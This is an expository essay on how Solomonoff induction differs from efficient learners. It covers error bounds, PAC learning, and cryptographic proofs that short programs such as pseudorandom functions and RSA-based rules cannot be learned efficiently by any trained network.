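# Cryptographic Hardness of Learning and the Gap Between Solomonoff Induction and Trained Networks

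## Solomonoff induction and efficient learning

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and combines their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. It learns any rule that has a short program from modest amounts of data. Real learners, including trained neural networks, have limited computing time and may be unable to learn some of these rules. For example, a cipher's program may be only a few dozen lines long, but if the cipher is secure, nobody without the key can learn to predict its output from examples in a feasible amount of time. This matters for the claim that when several goals fit an AI system's training data equally well, training favours the one with the shortest description. Solomonoff induction favours short descriptions by construction,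 but how far trained networks do so depends on how a limit on computing time changes the ideal.

### Description length and the universal prior

The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs the object on a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, illustrate this with two thousand-digit numbers. The first is all 9s and can be printed by a one-line loop, while the second is random and has no program much shorter than the number itself. Running time plays no part in the definition, so the shortest program may take a billion years to finish.

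K depends on the choice of machine, but switching machines changes it by at most the length of a program that translates between the two, and this length is the same for every object. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, cautions against relying too heavily on this bound, since for any one object we can choose a second machine on which its K differs by an arbitrarily large amount. The translation length becomes negligible over a long stream of data, but it may decide a comparison between two short hypotheses.

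The universal prior assigns each hypothesis a weight based on its description length. A hypothesis is any computable source of data, meaning that a program can generate its sequence, possibly using coin flips. Before any data arrive, a hypothesis ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights sum to at most 1 because, by convention, no complete program is the beginning of another.

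A second definition gives nearly the same distribution without any explicit preference for simplicity. It runs a universal machine on coin flips instead of a chosen program. The flips produce a given program of L bits with probability 2^(−L), so the probability M(x) that the machine's output begins with x is the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs, without padding, whose output begins with x. Short programs dominate the sum because the flips are more likely to produce them. Rathmanner and Hutter report that M agrees with the weighted mixture of hypotheses up to a constant factor. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts from the random programs and cautions that the total probability of all the codes for one hypothesis does not, in general, equal the weight of its shortest code, even up to a constant factor.

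The predicted probability that symbol a follows the data x is M(xa)/M(x). Programs whose output conflicts with the data are eliminated, and the others keep their relative weights. Suppose the data are fifty repetitions of 01, and that "repeat 01 for ever" takes 20 bits while "repeat 01 fifty times, then print only 1s" takes 40. Both programs fit the data, but the first has 2^20 (about a million) times the weight of the second, so the predicted probability that the next symbol is 0 is close to 1. If the next symbol is 1 instead, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one's share of the remaining weight rises.

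### The error bound

Let μ be the true source, which may be any computable one. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the method gives to each possible symbol and the true probability, square it, and add up the squares. The expected total over all steps, for ever, satisfies

Σₜ E[ Σₐ ( M(a | past) − μ(a | past) )² ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 + constant,

where the constant depends only on the machine. The result goes back to Solomonoff's work of 1978. As Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, point out, the bound holds for every computable source at once and does not grow with the length of the sequence. Since the total is finite over infinitely many steps, the errors must shrink towards zero.

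The reason is easiest to see when the source is deterministic and the method predicts the bit with more weight behind it. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the true program holds 2^(−K). Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the wrong bit held at least that much. After K mistakes, the total is at most 2^(−K). The true program is never eliminated and accounts for all of that weight, so no further mistake is possible. A source with a 1,000-bit program can therefore cause at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Hutter (1999), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, likewise finds only finitely many errors on any computable sequence. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a bound on probabilities instead of a count of mistakes. One minus the probability assigned to the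 correct symbol, summed over the whole sequence, is at most K ln 2, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit program.

Sources that involve chance need a little more work. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, set out the argument in three steps:

1. The mixture contains the true source as one of its terms, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every x, up to a constant factor. In logarithms, M falls behind the truth by no more than about K(μ) bits on any data whatever.
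2. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per step. The expected value of each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is never negative. All the steps together must therefore share a single budget of about K(μ) bits.
3. Pinsker's inequality converts a small divergence into a small ordinary difference between probabilities.

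They conclude that, for a source with a program of s bits, the predictions are within ε of the truth at all but a fraction δ of positions once the sequence has on the order of s/(ε²δ) blocks.

Learning a rule from labelled examples is a special case. Let the sequence consist of random inputs, each followed by the label that a rule f assigns to it. A program for this source needs only f and an instruction to flip coins, so its description length is K(f) plus a small constant. The error bound depends on this length, not on what f does with its input. A 256-bit secret key inside f raises K(f) by at most about 256 bits, which adds at most a few hundred units to the ideal method's error.

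### Why no computer can run it

Computing M(x) requires knowing which programs output x. Some programs run for a very long time before printing x, while others run forever and print nothing, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell the two kinds apart. A computer can estimate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that prints x. The estimate rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such values. Sterkenburg proves that no procedure approaches this ratio steadily from below, so a later estimate may be less accurate than an earlier one.

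A universal predictor, one that eventually learns every computable sequence, cannot be computable. Sterkenburg gives a simple form of the argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never does better on it than a coin flip, so it never learns the sequence.

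The sequence that defeats the predictor has a short program, only a few instructions longer than the predictor's own. But generating each bit takes more time than the predictor takes to make its prediction. Putnam's argument therefore produces rules that take longer to evaluate than the learner has time for, and it does not rule out learning rules that are fast to evaluate.

Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff induction is a useful ideal for machine learning. Any computable method counts as an approximation to it for some choice of machine, and every computable approximation loses the universality that made the ideal attractive. This is a good reply to the argument that networks inherit the guarantees of Solomonoff induction because they approximate it. It has less force against using the theory only as a measure of what a learner could infer from the data alone with unlimited computing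 time.

### Learning in feasible time

Leslie Valiant brought computing time into the theory in 1984 with Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) learning. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes the set-up. An unknown rule f labels each input, say a string of n bits, as 0 or 1. The learner knows in advance only that f belongs to a certain class, such as the rules that small circuits compute. It receives random inputs from a fixed but unknown distribution, each with its correct label, and outputs a hypothesis h. With probability at least 1 − δ, h must disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. In the basic model, this guarantee must hold for every rule in the class and every distribution.

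The definition treats the number of examples, or sample complexity, separately from the running time. A learner is efficient if both stay below some polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the rule. Servedio also requires that evaluating the hypothesis take no longer than running the learner. Without that condition, a learner could return the raw data with an instruction to search through all programs later, and every class would look easy to learn. The hypothesis need not have the same form as the rule, so a neural network that predicts the labels of a cipher would count as having learned the cipher, regardless of how it computed them.

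Learnability is a property of a class of rules. Any single fixed rule is trivial to learn, since a learner with the rule built in can output it without using the data. When theorists prove that no efficient algorithm learns certain short programs, they mean a family of programs, such as one cipher under all its possible keys.

For sample complexity there is a classical answer, the Occam bound, which Goldberg and colleagues prove in a few lines. Suppose that the learner always outputs a hypothesis that agrees with every example and that fits into ℓ bits. Take one bad hypothesis, meaning one that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Each random example exposes it with probability greater than ε, so it agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most 2^ℓ hypotheses of ℓ bits. The probability that any bad one among them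 agrees with all the examples is then at most 2^ℓ · e^(−εm). Setting this to δ or less and solving for m gives

m ≥ (1/ε)(ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

For a hypothesis of 1,000 bits with ε = δ = 0.01, the first term in the bracket is 693.1 and the second is 4.6. Dividing their sum by 0.01 gives about 69,800 examples. If each input has 1,000 bits, the whole training set takes up less than nine megabytes. The description length accounts for nearly all of the examples needed. Each extra bit adds about 69 examples, while cutting the risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only about 920. The figure is also consistent with the bound for Solomonoff induction, since a method that makes at most 1,000 mistakes in total has an error rate of at most 1 percent over 100,000 examples.

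This calculation leaves out computing time. The proof assumes that the learner can find a hypothesis that fits the data, but doesn't show how. The obvious method is to try all 2^1000 candidates, or about 10^301. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 10^283 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. So although 69,800 examples would be enough to single out a good hypothesis, exhaustive search could not find it in practice.

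Some classes of rules can be learned without trying every candidate. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of linear threshold rules, which label an input according to whether a weighted sum of its bits passes a threshold, as a single artificial neuron does. The number of such rules on n bits grows exponentially in n², so trying them one by one is infeasible. But a rule fits the examples if its weights satisfy a list of linear inequalities, which linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can solve in polynomial time. A class with a huge number of candidates is therefore not necessarily hard to learn, and each class has to be studied to see whether its structure lets a learner skip most of the search.

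A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which usually start at random values. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on the training examples, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), calculates the direction at each step from a small random batch of examples. The procedure only follows the local slope of the error and never goes through a list of programs. Training a network of feasible size for a feasible number of steps takes feasible time, so it cannot learn anything that is beyond every efficient learner.

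One line of research connects trained networks to Solomonoff induction more directly. It considers a network trained on sequences from many sources, drawn with frequencies given by the universal prior. The network is trained to minimise log loss, the usual penalty for giving a low probability to what comes next, and the predictor with the lowest possible loss is exactly the Solomonoff mixture. Li and Teng showed that if training falls short of this optimum by η bits, the extra squared error is only of the order of η on average over the sources, but can reach the order of η · 2^K for a particular source of description length K. With K at 30 bits and η at a thousandth of a bit, the ideal method has a total error of about 21, while the nearly ideal one may have a total error of around a million. This worst case is artificial. Li and Teng construct it by replacing the ideal predictor's predictions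 with coin-flip guesses after one rare opening of the sequence, and they do not argue that gradient descent produces such predictors. Their theorem also does not address how much computing time a network would need to get within η bits of the optimum. Even so, it shows that excellent average performance does not guarantee competence on a particular rule unless the rule is very short.

### Two gaps

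Two separate gaps lie between Solomonoff induction and a trainable network, and they are easy to conflate as "uncomputable in practice".

The first gap lies between the uncomputable ideal and methods that a computer could run given exponential time. In principle, a learner can close it easily by capping the length of programs and the number of steps, running every program under the cap, discarding those that conflict with the data, and predicting by a vote among the rest. The argument about halving weights still holds for any rule under the cap, so the method needs no more data than the ideal does to learn such a rule. The same cap gives a time-bounded version of description length, which counts only programs that finish within t steps. However, the method's running time doubles with every extra bit of program length allowed.

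Speed priors replace the hard cap with lower weights for slow computations. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that their version can predict sequences from any source whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time. Computing this prior takes doubly exponential time in general, and exponential time on sequences that a polynomial-time program generates. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute it. By Putnam's construction, every polynomial-time predictor fails on some sequence that can be generated in polynomial time, whereas the speed prior learns all such sequences. Crossing the first gap therefore excludes the rules that take too long to evaluate. This loss matters little for the study of networks, because a network of feasible size could not carry out those rules even if somebody set its weights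 by hand.

The second gap is between exponential and polynomial time. Capping running time does not close it, because the rules in question are already short and quick to evaluate, and the whole difficulty is finding them. Putnam's argument does not apply here because it defeats a predictor with a sequence that takes more time to compute than the predictor has. An efficient learner may spend far more time than the rule takes to evaluate, such as n^10 steps to learn a rule that runs in n^2 steps.

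Nobody can currently determine whether such learners exist without relying on an unproven assumption. If P equals NP, which would mean roughly that finding a solution is never much harder than checking one, the second gap disappears, because checking whether a short and fast program fits the data is easy. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, and cryptography depends on this. Goldberg and colleagues show that if secure cryptography exists, no efficient algorithm can learn the rules that small circuits compute, even if it only has to predict slightly better than a coin flip on average over rules and inputs. Their proof uses pseudorandom functions, which are quick to evaluate but which no feasible test can distinguish from random functions.

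## Proofs from cryptography that some short programs cannot be learned

In 1950 Turing described a small program on a Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies "to be able to predict any replies to untried values". *Pseudorandom Functions*, Bogdanov and Rosen's survey of the functions that later made this claim precise, opens with his remark. Turing offered no proof, but in the 1980s cryptographers proved that, if one-way functions exist, there are short programs whose replies no efficient learner of any design can predict.

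### From one-way functions to pseudorandom functions

A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding an input that f maps to f(x). A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in the input length. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer.

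A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. A test is any algorithm that reads a string and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between its probability of outputting 1 on the generator's strings and on random strings, and the generator is secure if every efficient test has negligible advantage. The generator's strings are still far from random, because a generator that stretches 128 bits into 256 can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings. A test with unlimited time could detect this by trying every seed.

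A pseudorandom function extends the idea to a table too large to write down. A random function from n-bit inputs to single bits is a list of 2^n coin flips, which no computer could store for n = 128. A pseudorandom function F_K imitates such a list using a short random key K. Anyone who has the key can compute F_K(x) quickly. A test without the key can request outputs for any inputs, choosing each input based on earlier outputs, and still cannot tell F_K from a random function with more than negligible advantage. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) describes such a function as random access to an exponentially long pad of coin flips.

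A one-way function only has to be hard to invert, but a pseudorandom function must meet the much stronger requirement of showing no detectable pattern, even to a test that chooses the inputs. Even so, Bogdanov and Rosen report that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. The proof combines a construction by Goldreich and colleagues, which builds a pseudorandom function from any pseudorandom generator, with a later result that builds a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function.

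The construction needs a generator G that turns a k-bit seed into 2k bits. G₀(s) denotes the first half of its output on seed s, and G₁(s) the second half. These define a binary tree with the key K at the root, where a node that holds the string s has G₀(s) as its left child and G₁(s) as its right child. An n-bit input is a path down the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and the output is the string at the end of the path. For the input 011, the output is G₁(G₁(G₀(K))). For a one-bit output, the program returns the first bit of that string. The tree has 2^n leaves, but reaching any one of them takes only n runs of G, and the program consists of G, a loop and the k bits of the key.

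The lecture notes for *CSCI 5440* (2020), a cryptography course at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, prove that the outputs are pseudorandom by replacing the tree with a random function one level at a time. Let tree i be the tree in which fresh random strings fill the nodes at level i, and G computes everything below them. Tree 0 is the real construction, because its only random string is the key at the root. Tree n has independent random strings at all its leaves, so it is a truly random function. Trees i and i + 1 differ only in whether the strings at level i + 1 are outputs of G on random seeds or fresh random strings. A test that submits q inputs reaches at most q of those seeds. If no efficient test can distinguish one output of G from random with advantage above ε, then none can distinguish q outputs from random with advantage above qε. Over all n levels, an efficient test's advantage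 in distinguishing the real construction from a random function is therefore at most nqε.

For inputs of 128 bits, about a billion queries (2^30) and ε = 2^(−100), the total is 2^(−63). Because of the factor nq, the key must be roughly twice as long as the generator's seed to give the same security, according to the calculation in the notes. The function is also slow because it runs G n times in succession. In practice, cryptographers prefer designs such as the AES cipher, which are far faster but have no comparable proof.

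### From a learner to a test

Suppose that an efficient learner L trains on examples of F_K, for a random key K, and then predicts the label of a new random input with probability 1/2 + γ. Labels are single bits, so guessing would give 1/2. We can turn L into a test T that has access to an unknown function g and must decide whether g is F_K or a random function R:

1. T runs L. Each time L requires an example, T draws a random input x, obtains g(x) and passes the pair to L.
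2. When L has finished training, T draws a fresh random input x* and runs L's prediction rule on it.
3. T obtains g(x*) and outputs 1 if the prediction was correct, and 0 if not.

If g is F_K, then T outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + γ, because that is L's probability of predicting F_K correctly. If g is the random function, the label R(x*) is a coin flip independent of the examples L received, so L is right with probability 1/2 unless x* is among the training inputs. Goldberg and colleagues note that this chance is negligible. With a trillion examples and 128-bit inputs, it is about 3 in 10^27. The advantage of T is therefore within that amount of γ, and T is efficient because L is. Since no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage against a pseudorandom function, γ must be negligible.

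The argument bounds the learner's average success over keys, so L could still do very well on some keys if it did worse than chance on others. We can rule this out by having the test estimate L's accuracy after training, a variant that Servedio also describes. The test tries L's hypothesis on 1,000 fresh inputs and outputs 1 if it gets more than 600 right. With a random function, this happens less than once in a hundred million runs. If L reached 65 percent accuracy on even one key in a thousand, the test would output 1 about once in a thousand runs on F_K, giving it an advantage of about 0.001, which is far from negligible. So L must stay close to chance on all but a negligible fraction of keys.

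L can be any feasible way of training a neural network, with any architecture, loss function or schedule, because T only runs it. Bogdanov and Rosen point out that every learning algorithm is therefore a potential attack on a cipher. They also suggest that anyone who believes an algorithm learns a certain class of rules should try it on the candidate pseudorandom functions in that class.

### Hypotheses, inputs and queries

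The test T uses only the learner's predictions, not the form of its hypothesis. This matters because some hardness results hold only when the hypothesis must take a particular form. Kearns and Valiant give an example in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, using rules that are true when every condition in at least one of two lists holds. Learning such a rule is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check) if the hypothesis must have the same form, but a learner that may use a richer type of formula can do it in polynomial time. Changing the form doesn't help with a pseudorandom function, because any hypothesis that predicts well and runs quickly is enough to break it.

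The inputs in the proof are uniformly random strings. This matters because the basic PAC model requires success on every distribution of inputs, so a class may count as hard only because of a distribution that would never arise in practice. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. It assumes that one-way functions exist, and also "evasive" sets, whose members are easy to recognise although an efficient sampler can produce hardly any beyond those built into it. Under these assumptions, there is a class of small circuits that no efficient learner can learn on all distributions, but that one learner can learn on every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Pseudorandom functions remain hard to learn even with this restriction on distributions, since coin flips are enough to sample uniform inputs. The paper also extends the classical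 argument to uniform inputs from any set of more than polynomial size, since a learner could memorise the labels on a smaller set.

Letting the learner choose its own inputs does not help either, because the test T can pass a chosen input to g as easily as a random one. In the version from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the learner also chooses its test input, as long as it has not already asked for that input's label, and it still does no better than a coin flip. Valiant made the basic observation in the 1984 paper on PAC learning. As Servedio explains it, any class of rules that contains a family of pseudorandom functions is hard to learn, even with uniform inputs and chosen queries. Small Boolean circuits can compute such functions, so they are hard to learn as a class.

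Queries make some other problems much easier. A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once, from left to right, and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Efficient learners can learn finite automata with queries, but Kearns and Valiant proved that learning them from random examples alone is as hard as breaking the RSA cryptosystem. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov showed, under the same assumptions as Kearns and Valiant, that queries do not make Boolean formulae, constant-depth threshold circuits, or unions of finite automata learnable. They used encryption schemes that remain secure even if an attacker can have other messages of its choice decrypted. For a learner of the decryption rule, each such decryption answers a query.

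Angluin and Kharitonov also used digital signatures to make queries useless for a given class. Starting from any rule on inputs x, they define a new rule whose input contains x, a signature on x and a record of the signature check. The new rule outputs 1 only if the signature is valid and the old rule outputs 1 on x. A learner cannot forge signatures, so if it makes up an input with a new x, the answer is 0 and gives it no information. Its other queries can only concern values of x whose labels it has already seen. They apply this to DNF formulae, which are an "or" of several "and" clauses. If one-way functions exist that small circuits cannot invert, then either random examples are enough to learn DNF formulae, at least for distributions that small circuits can generate, or DNF formulae cannot be learned even with queries. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) extends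 the hardness to regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers use. Under the same assumption and one of three further ones, no efficient learner with queries can learn even the regular expressions whose size is a small power of the input length.

The difficulty of learning DNF formulae depends on the distribution of inputs. Servedio reports a 1997 algorithm that learns them in polynomial time when the inputs are uniform and the learner can make queries. Pseudorandom functions remain hard to learn under the same conditions.

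### Kearns and Valiant's reduction from public-key encryption

Small circuits are a very broad class, so simpler rules could be learnable even if small circuits in general are not. Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest rules that are still hard to learn, and took them from public-key encryption. Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, but keeps the decryption key secret. Eve, an eavesdropper, can run the public program on messages she makes up. Each run gives her an encrypted message paired with its original, which is a labelled example of the decryption rule. If an efficient algorithm could learn the rule from such examples, Eve could use it to read Alice's messages.

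With a one-time pad, by contrast, Alice and Bob share a long list of random bits and use each bit once. Eve cannot read those messages either, but no short rule connects them to their originals, so no amount of computing would help her. A public-key system does have a short decryption rule, which Alice uses, so the learning problem has a small solution.

Their reduction starts from RSA, in which Alice picks two large primes p and q and publishes N = pq and an exponent e. To encrypt a number x, one computes r, the remainder when x^e is divided by N. Alice also knows an exponent d for which r^d leaves the remainder x on division by N. Computing d is easy given p and q, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find it from N and e alone. The learning problem is to predict the last bit of x, that is, whether x is odd. The input contains N, e, r and the remainders when r²,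 r⁴, r⁸ and so on are divided by N.

Eve can generate as many examples as the learner requires by choosing x, noting its last bit, and computing r and its repeated squares. Suppose the learner then outputs a hypothesis that beats chance by at least 1 over some polynomial. When Eve intercepts a real message r, she can compute its repeated squares and apply the hypothesis to guess the last bit of x with slightly better than even odds. Alexi, Chor, Goldreich and Schnorr had already proved that even this small advantage is enough to recover the whole of x efficiently, so Eve could use the learner to break RSA.

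Including the repeated squares in the input keeps the rule simple. Computing r^d means multiplying together the powers of r whose exponents add up to d. Producing those powers normally takes a long chain of squarings, each of which depends on the one before. But squaring requires no secret, so supplying the powers gives Eve no information she couldn't compute herself. The rule then only has to choose some of the supplied numbers and multiply them, which a circuit of logarithmic depth can do.

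For example, let p = 5 and q = 11, so N = 55, and let e = 3 and d = 27. The message 7 is encrypted as 13, because 7³ = 343 = 6 × 55 + 13. The supplied powers of 13, with exponents 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, leave remainders 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31 when divided by 55. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, Alice's rule multiplies 31, 36, 4 and 13. Only the choice of which remainders to multiply is secret. Dividing the product by 55 leaves 7, the original message, and the label is its last bit, 1.

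Kearns and Valiant give similar reductions from factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and from deciding whether a number is a square modulo N. In the second reduction, the learner needs examples of both squares and non-squares, but Eve can only make squares easily and cannot recognise a non-square. She picks a candidate from a set in which half the numbers are non-squares and multiplies it by random squares to produce her negative examples. If the candidate was a square, the training run is useless. She can detect this by comparing how the hypothesis behaves on known squares and on random members of the set, and she repeats the process until a run works.

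Any of the three problems would become easy if an efficient algorithm could learn any of the following three classes, even with only a slight advantage over chance:

| Class | How a rule in the class works | How the hardness reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean formulae | "and", "or" and "not" gates, with each result used only once | A polynomial-size formula can replace any circuit of logarithmic depth |
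| Acyclic finite automata | One pass over an input of fixed length, with a limited number of states | An earlier reduction from formulae by Pitt and Warmuth |
| Threshold circuits of constant depth | A fixed number of layers of gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1 | Known circuits for multiplying many numbers in a few layers |

The last class is closest to neural networks, and Kearns and Valiant describe it as a simplified form of them. The weakness of their result is that the inputs are encrypted messages with their powers attached, which look nothing like uniformly random strings.

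### How shallow the hard circuits can be

*Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* (Kharitonov, 1993) removed this weakness. It used the Blum, Blum and Shub generator, which starts from a secret square modulo a Blum integer, keeps squaring the result, and outputs the last bit of each number. The obvious rule to build from this generator outputs the i-th bit on input i. If factoring is hard, no efficient test can tell a polynomially long run of consecutive bits from random. But random inputs select bits scattered over an exponentially long sequence, and there was no proof that efficient tests also fail on those.

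Kharitonov therefore used only the last k binary digits of the input, so that the rule repeats the first 2^k bits of the sequence. For any learner, one can choose k so that 2^k is polynomially larger than the number of steps the learner takes. The learner then never sees most of the bits, and predicting them would break the generator. So every efficient learner fails on some of the rules, even when the inputs are uniformly distributed and the learner can make queries. A slower polynomial-time learner would succeed on those rules by writing out all 2^k bits, but would fail on others with a larger k.

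Boolean formulae and constant-depth threshold circuits can evaluate these rules if some values are computed in advance and built in. Kharitonov extended the result from uniform inputs to every distribution except those so concentrated that a new input has a good chance of repeating an old one. On those distributions, memorising a few labels beats guessing.

Naor and Reingold's *Number theoretic constructions of efficient pseudo random functions* builds full pseudorandom functions on the assumption that factoring Blum integers is hard. According to Servedio, five layers of majority gates are enough to compute them. A majority gate outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1, so it is an artificial neuron with equal weights. Modern networks mostly use ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units can replace one majority gate.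 If s is the number of inputs that are 1 and t is the number needed for the gate to output 1, then ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t) equals 1 when s is at least t and 0 when it is smaller. So a network with about five hidden layers and polynomially many units can compute a function that no efficient learner can learn from examples, even though someone who knew the key could write down the network's weights without training.

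*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) proves hardness for even shallower ReLU networks, with two hidden layers, uniformly random inputs and noiseless labels. The input is a matrix of numbers modulo a prime q. The rule multiplies it by a secret vector, mixes the entries of the result in a fixed way, divides by q, rounds down, and adds up the rounded numbers modulo q. The rounding discards enough information to make the secret hard to recover, although the same input always gets the same label. Qian showed that an efficient learner for these networks would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in every lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). This holds even if the learner runs on a quantum computer, which could break the rules based on factoring. The proof checker Lean has verified the main theorems. The result doesn't cover learners that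 can choose which inputs to see labeled. Exhaustive search can identify the secret from a number of examples proportional to the secret's length.

If the inputs need not be uniformly distributed, even networks with a single hidden layer can be hard to learn. Servedio describes a result of Klivans and Sherstov about rules that output 1 when an input passes all of several linear threshold tests. A single test is easy to learn by linear programming, but if a certain lattice problem is hard, combinations of n^c tests on n-bit inputs are hard to learn for any fixed c > 0.

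Circuits with a constant number of layers and only "and", "or" and "not" gates cannot compute a majority, and they are easier to learn. An algorithm by Linial, Mansour and Nisan learns them from uniform examples in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent of n grows as a power of log n. This is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exhaustive search. Kharitonov showed that no algorithm can improve on it by much if factoring is hard even for algorithms that run in somewhat less than exponential time. In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021), Daniely and Vardi showed that even three-layer circuits cannot be learned in polynomial time, assuming that a secure pseudorandom generator exists in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. The gap between the ideal and the efficient learner is therefore moderate for these circuits, and it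 becomes wide when they are given the threshold gates that neural networks have.

### A known program with a 128-bit key

One example illustrates the size of the gap. A published cipher program computes one output bit from a 128-bit input and a 128-bit key. The key is random and secret. The learner knows the program and receives random inputs, each labeled with its output bit.

For a good cipher, the labels under a wrong key match the true ones about half the time, as if by coin flips. A given wrong key therefore fits m examples with probability 2^(−m), and since there are about 2^128 wrong keys, the expected number that fit is 2^(128−m). After 128 examples, about one wrong key is left. After 150, the expected number is 2^(−22), so the chance that any wrong key still fits is about one in four million. The Occam bound with ε = δ = 0.01 gives a much larger figure, about 9,300 examples, because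 it allows for hypotheses that err on only 1 percent of inputs, while every wrong key here errs on about half.

There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. A machine that tried 10^18 of them every second would need about 10^13 years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average it would find the right key halfway through. More examples would not shorten the search. Kharitonov likewise notes that a learner may succeed with few examples if it runs long enough to break the underlying generator.

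Solomonoff induction reaches the answer from the same data. Suppose the reference machine has the cipher built in, so that "the labels come from the cipher with key K" takes 20 bits plus the 128 bits of the key, and "the labels are coin flips" takes 10 bits. Initially, the coin-flip hypothesis has weight 2^(−10), and the keys have a combined weight of 2^(−20). Each new label halves the weight of the coin-flip hypothesis, which gave that label a probability of one half, and eliminates about half of the surviving keys. The two weights therefore fall together. During this time, Solomonoff induction also does no better than guessing, because both hypotheses predict the next label at about fifty-fifty.

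The predictions improve once the labels have ruled out the wrong keys. The true key keeps its weight of 2^(−148), while the weight of the coin-flip hypothesis halves with each label. The two are equal after 138 examples. After 150, the odds favour the true key by about 4,000 to 1, and the predictions are almost certainly right from then on. The method makes about 69 mistakes on average, within the limit of about 148 from the halving argument. If the cipher were not built in and its program took 5,000 bits, the true hypothesis would outweigh the coin-flip hypothesis only after about 5,100 labels, which is still a small amount of data.

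An efficient learner with the same 150 examples stays at chance. If the cipher is secure, it also stays at chance with a trillion.

### What the theorem says about fixed functions and short keys

The theorem does not cover any single fixed function, such as a cipher whose key is 128 zeros, because a learner could have that function built in. Bogdanov and Rosen stress that the definition of a pseudorandom function makes sense only if the key is secret from the test.

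The proofs assume that the learner, including its architecture, training procedure and any built-in knowledge, is fixed before the key is drawn at random. Such a learner fails on all but a negligible fraction of keys. A standard network that was not designed with the all-zero key in mind will probably fail on that key too, but the proofs do not guarantee it. A fixed mathematical rule with no key, such as the parity of the n-th digit of π, may also be hard for trained networks to learn from examples, but these proofs do not show that it is.

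The cipher's program is short, but the description of a hard rule must also include the key, and random keys do not compress. There are fewer than 2^118 programs shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one 128-bit key in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the key. The description of the rule in the example is therefore about 128 bits longer than the cipher program.

Those bits also make the rule hard to learn, but only when there are too many of them for a learner to search every possibility. With a 40-bit key, the machine above would finish its search in about a microsecond. In general, there are only about n^c programs of c·log₂ n bits, so a polynomial-time learner can try all the ones that run quickly. For n = 1,000, a billion attempts are enough to try every such program up to about 30 bits long.

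The RSA rule of Kearns and Valiant is an exception because N is part of every input and determines its own prime factors. A program could factor N by trying every possible divisor, then decrypt, and so label every example correctly without a built-in key. Ordinary description length ignores running time, so this program is allowed and the key adds nothing to the length of the rule. Time-bounded description length excludes the program because it is too slow. As far as anyone knows, a program that runs fast enough on an ordinary computer must have the factors, or something equivalent, built in, which adds to its length.

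## What an efficient version of Solomonoff induction would require

The obvious way to make Solomonoff induction practical is to ignore programs that run too long. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, trace this idea to Solomonoff's 1964 work. Even with a time limit on programs, the method still takes exponential time. Whether a polynomial-time version exists depends almost entirely on whether one-way functions exist.

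### Charging programs for running time

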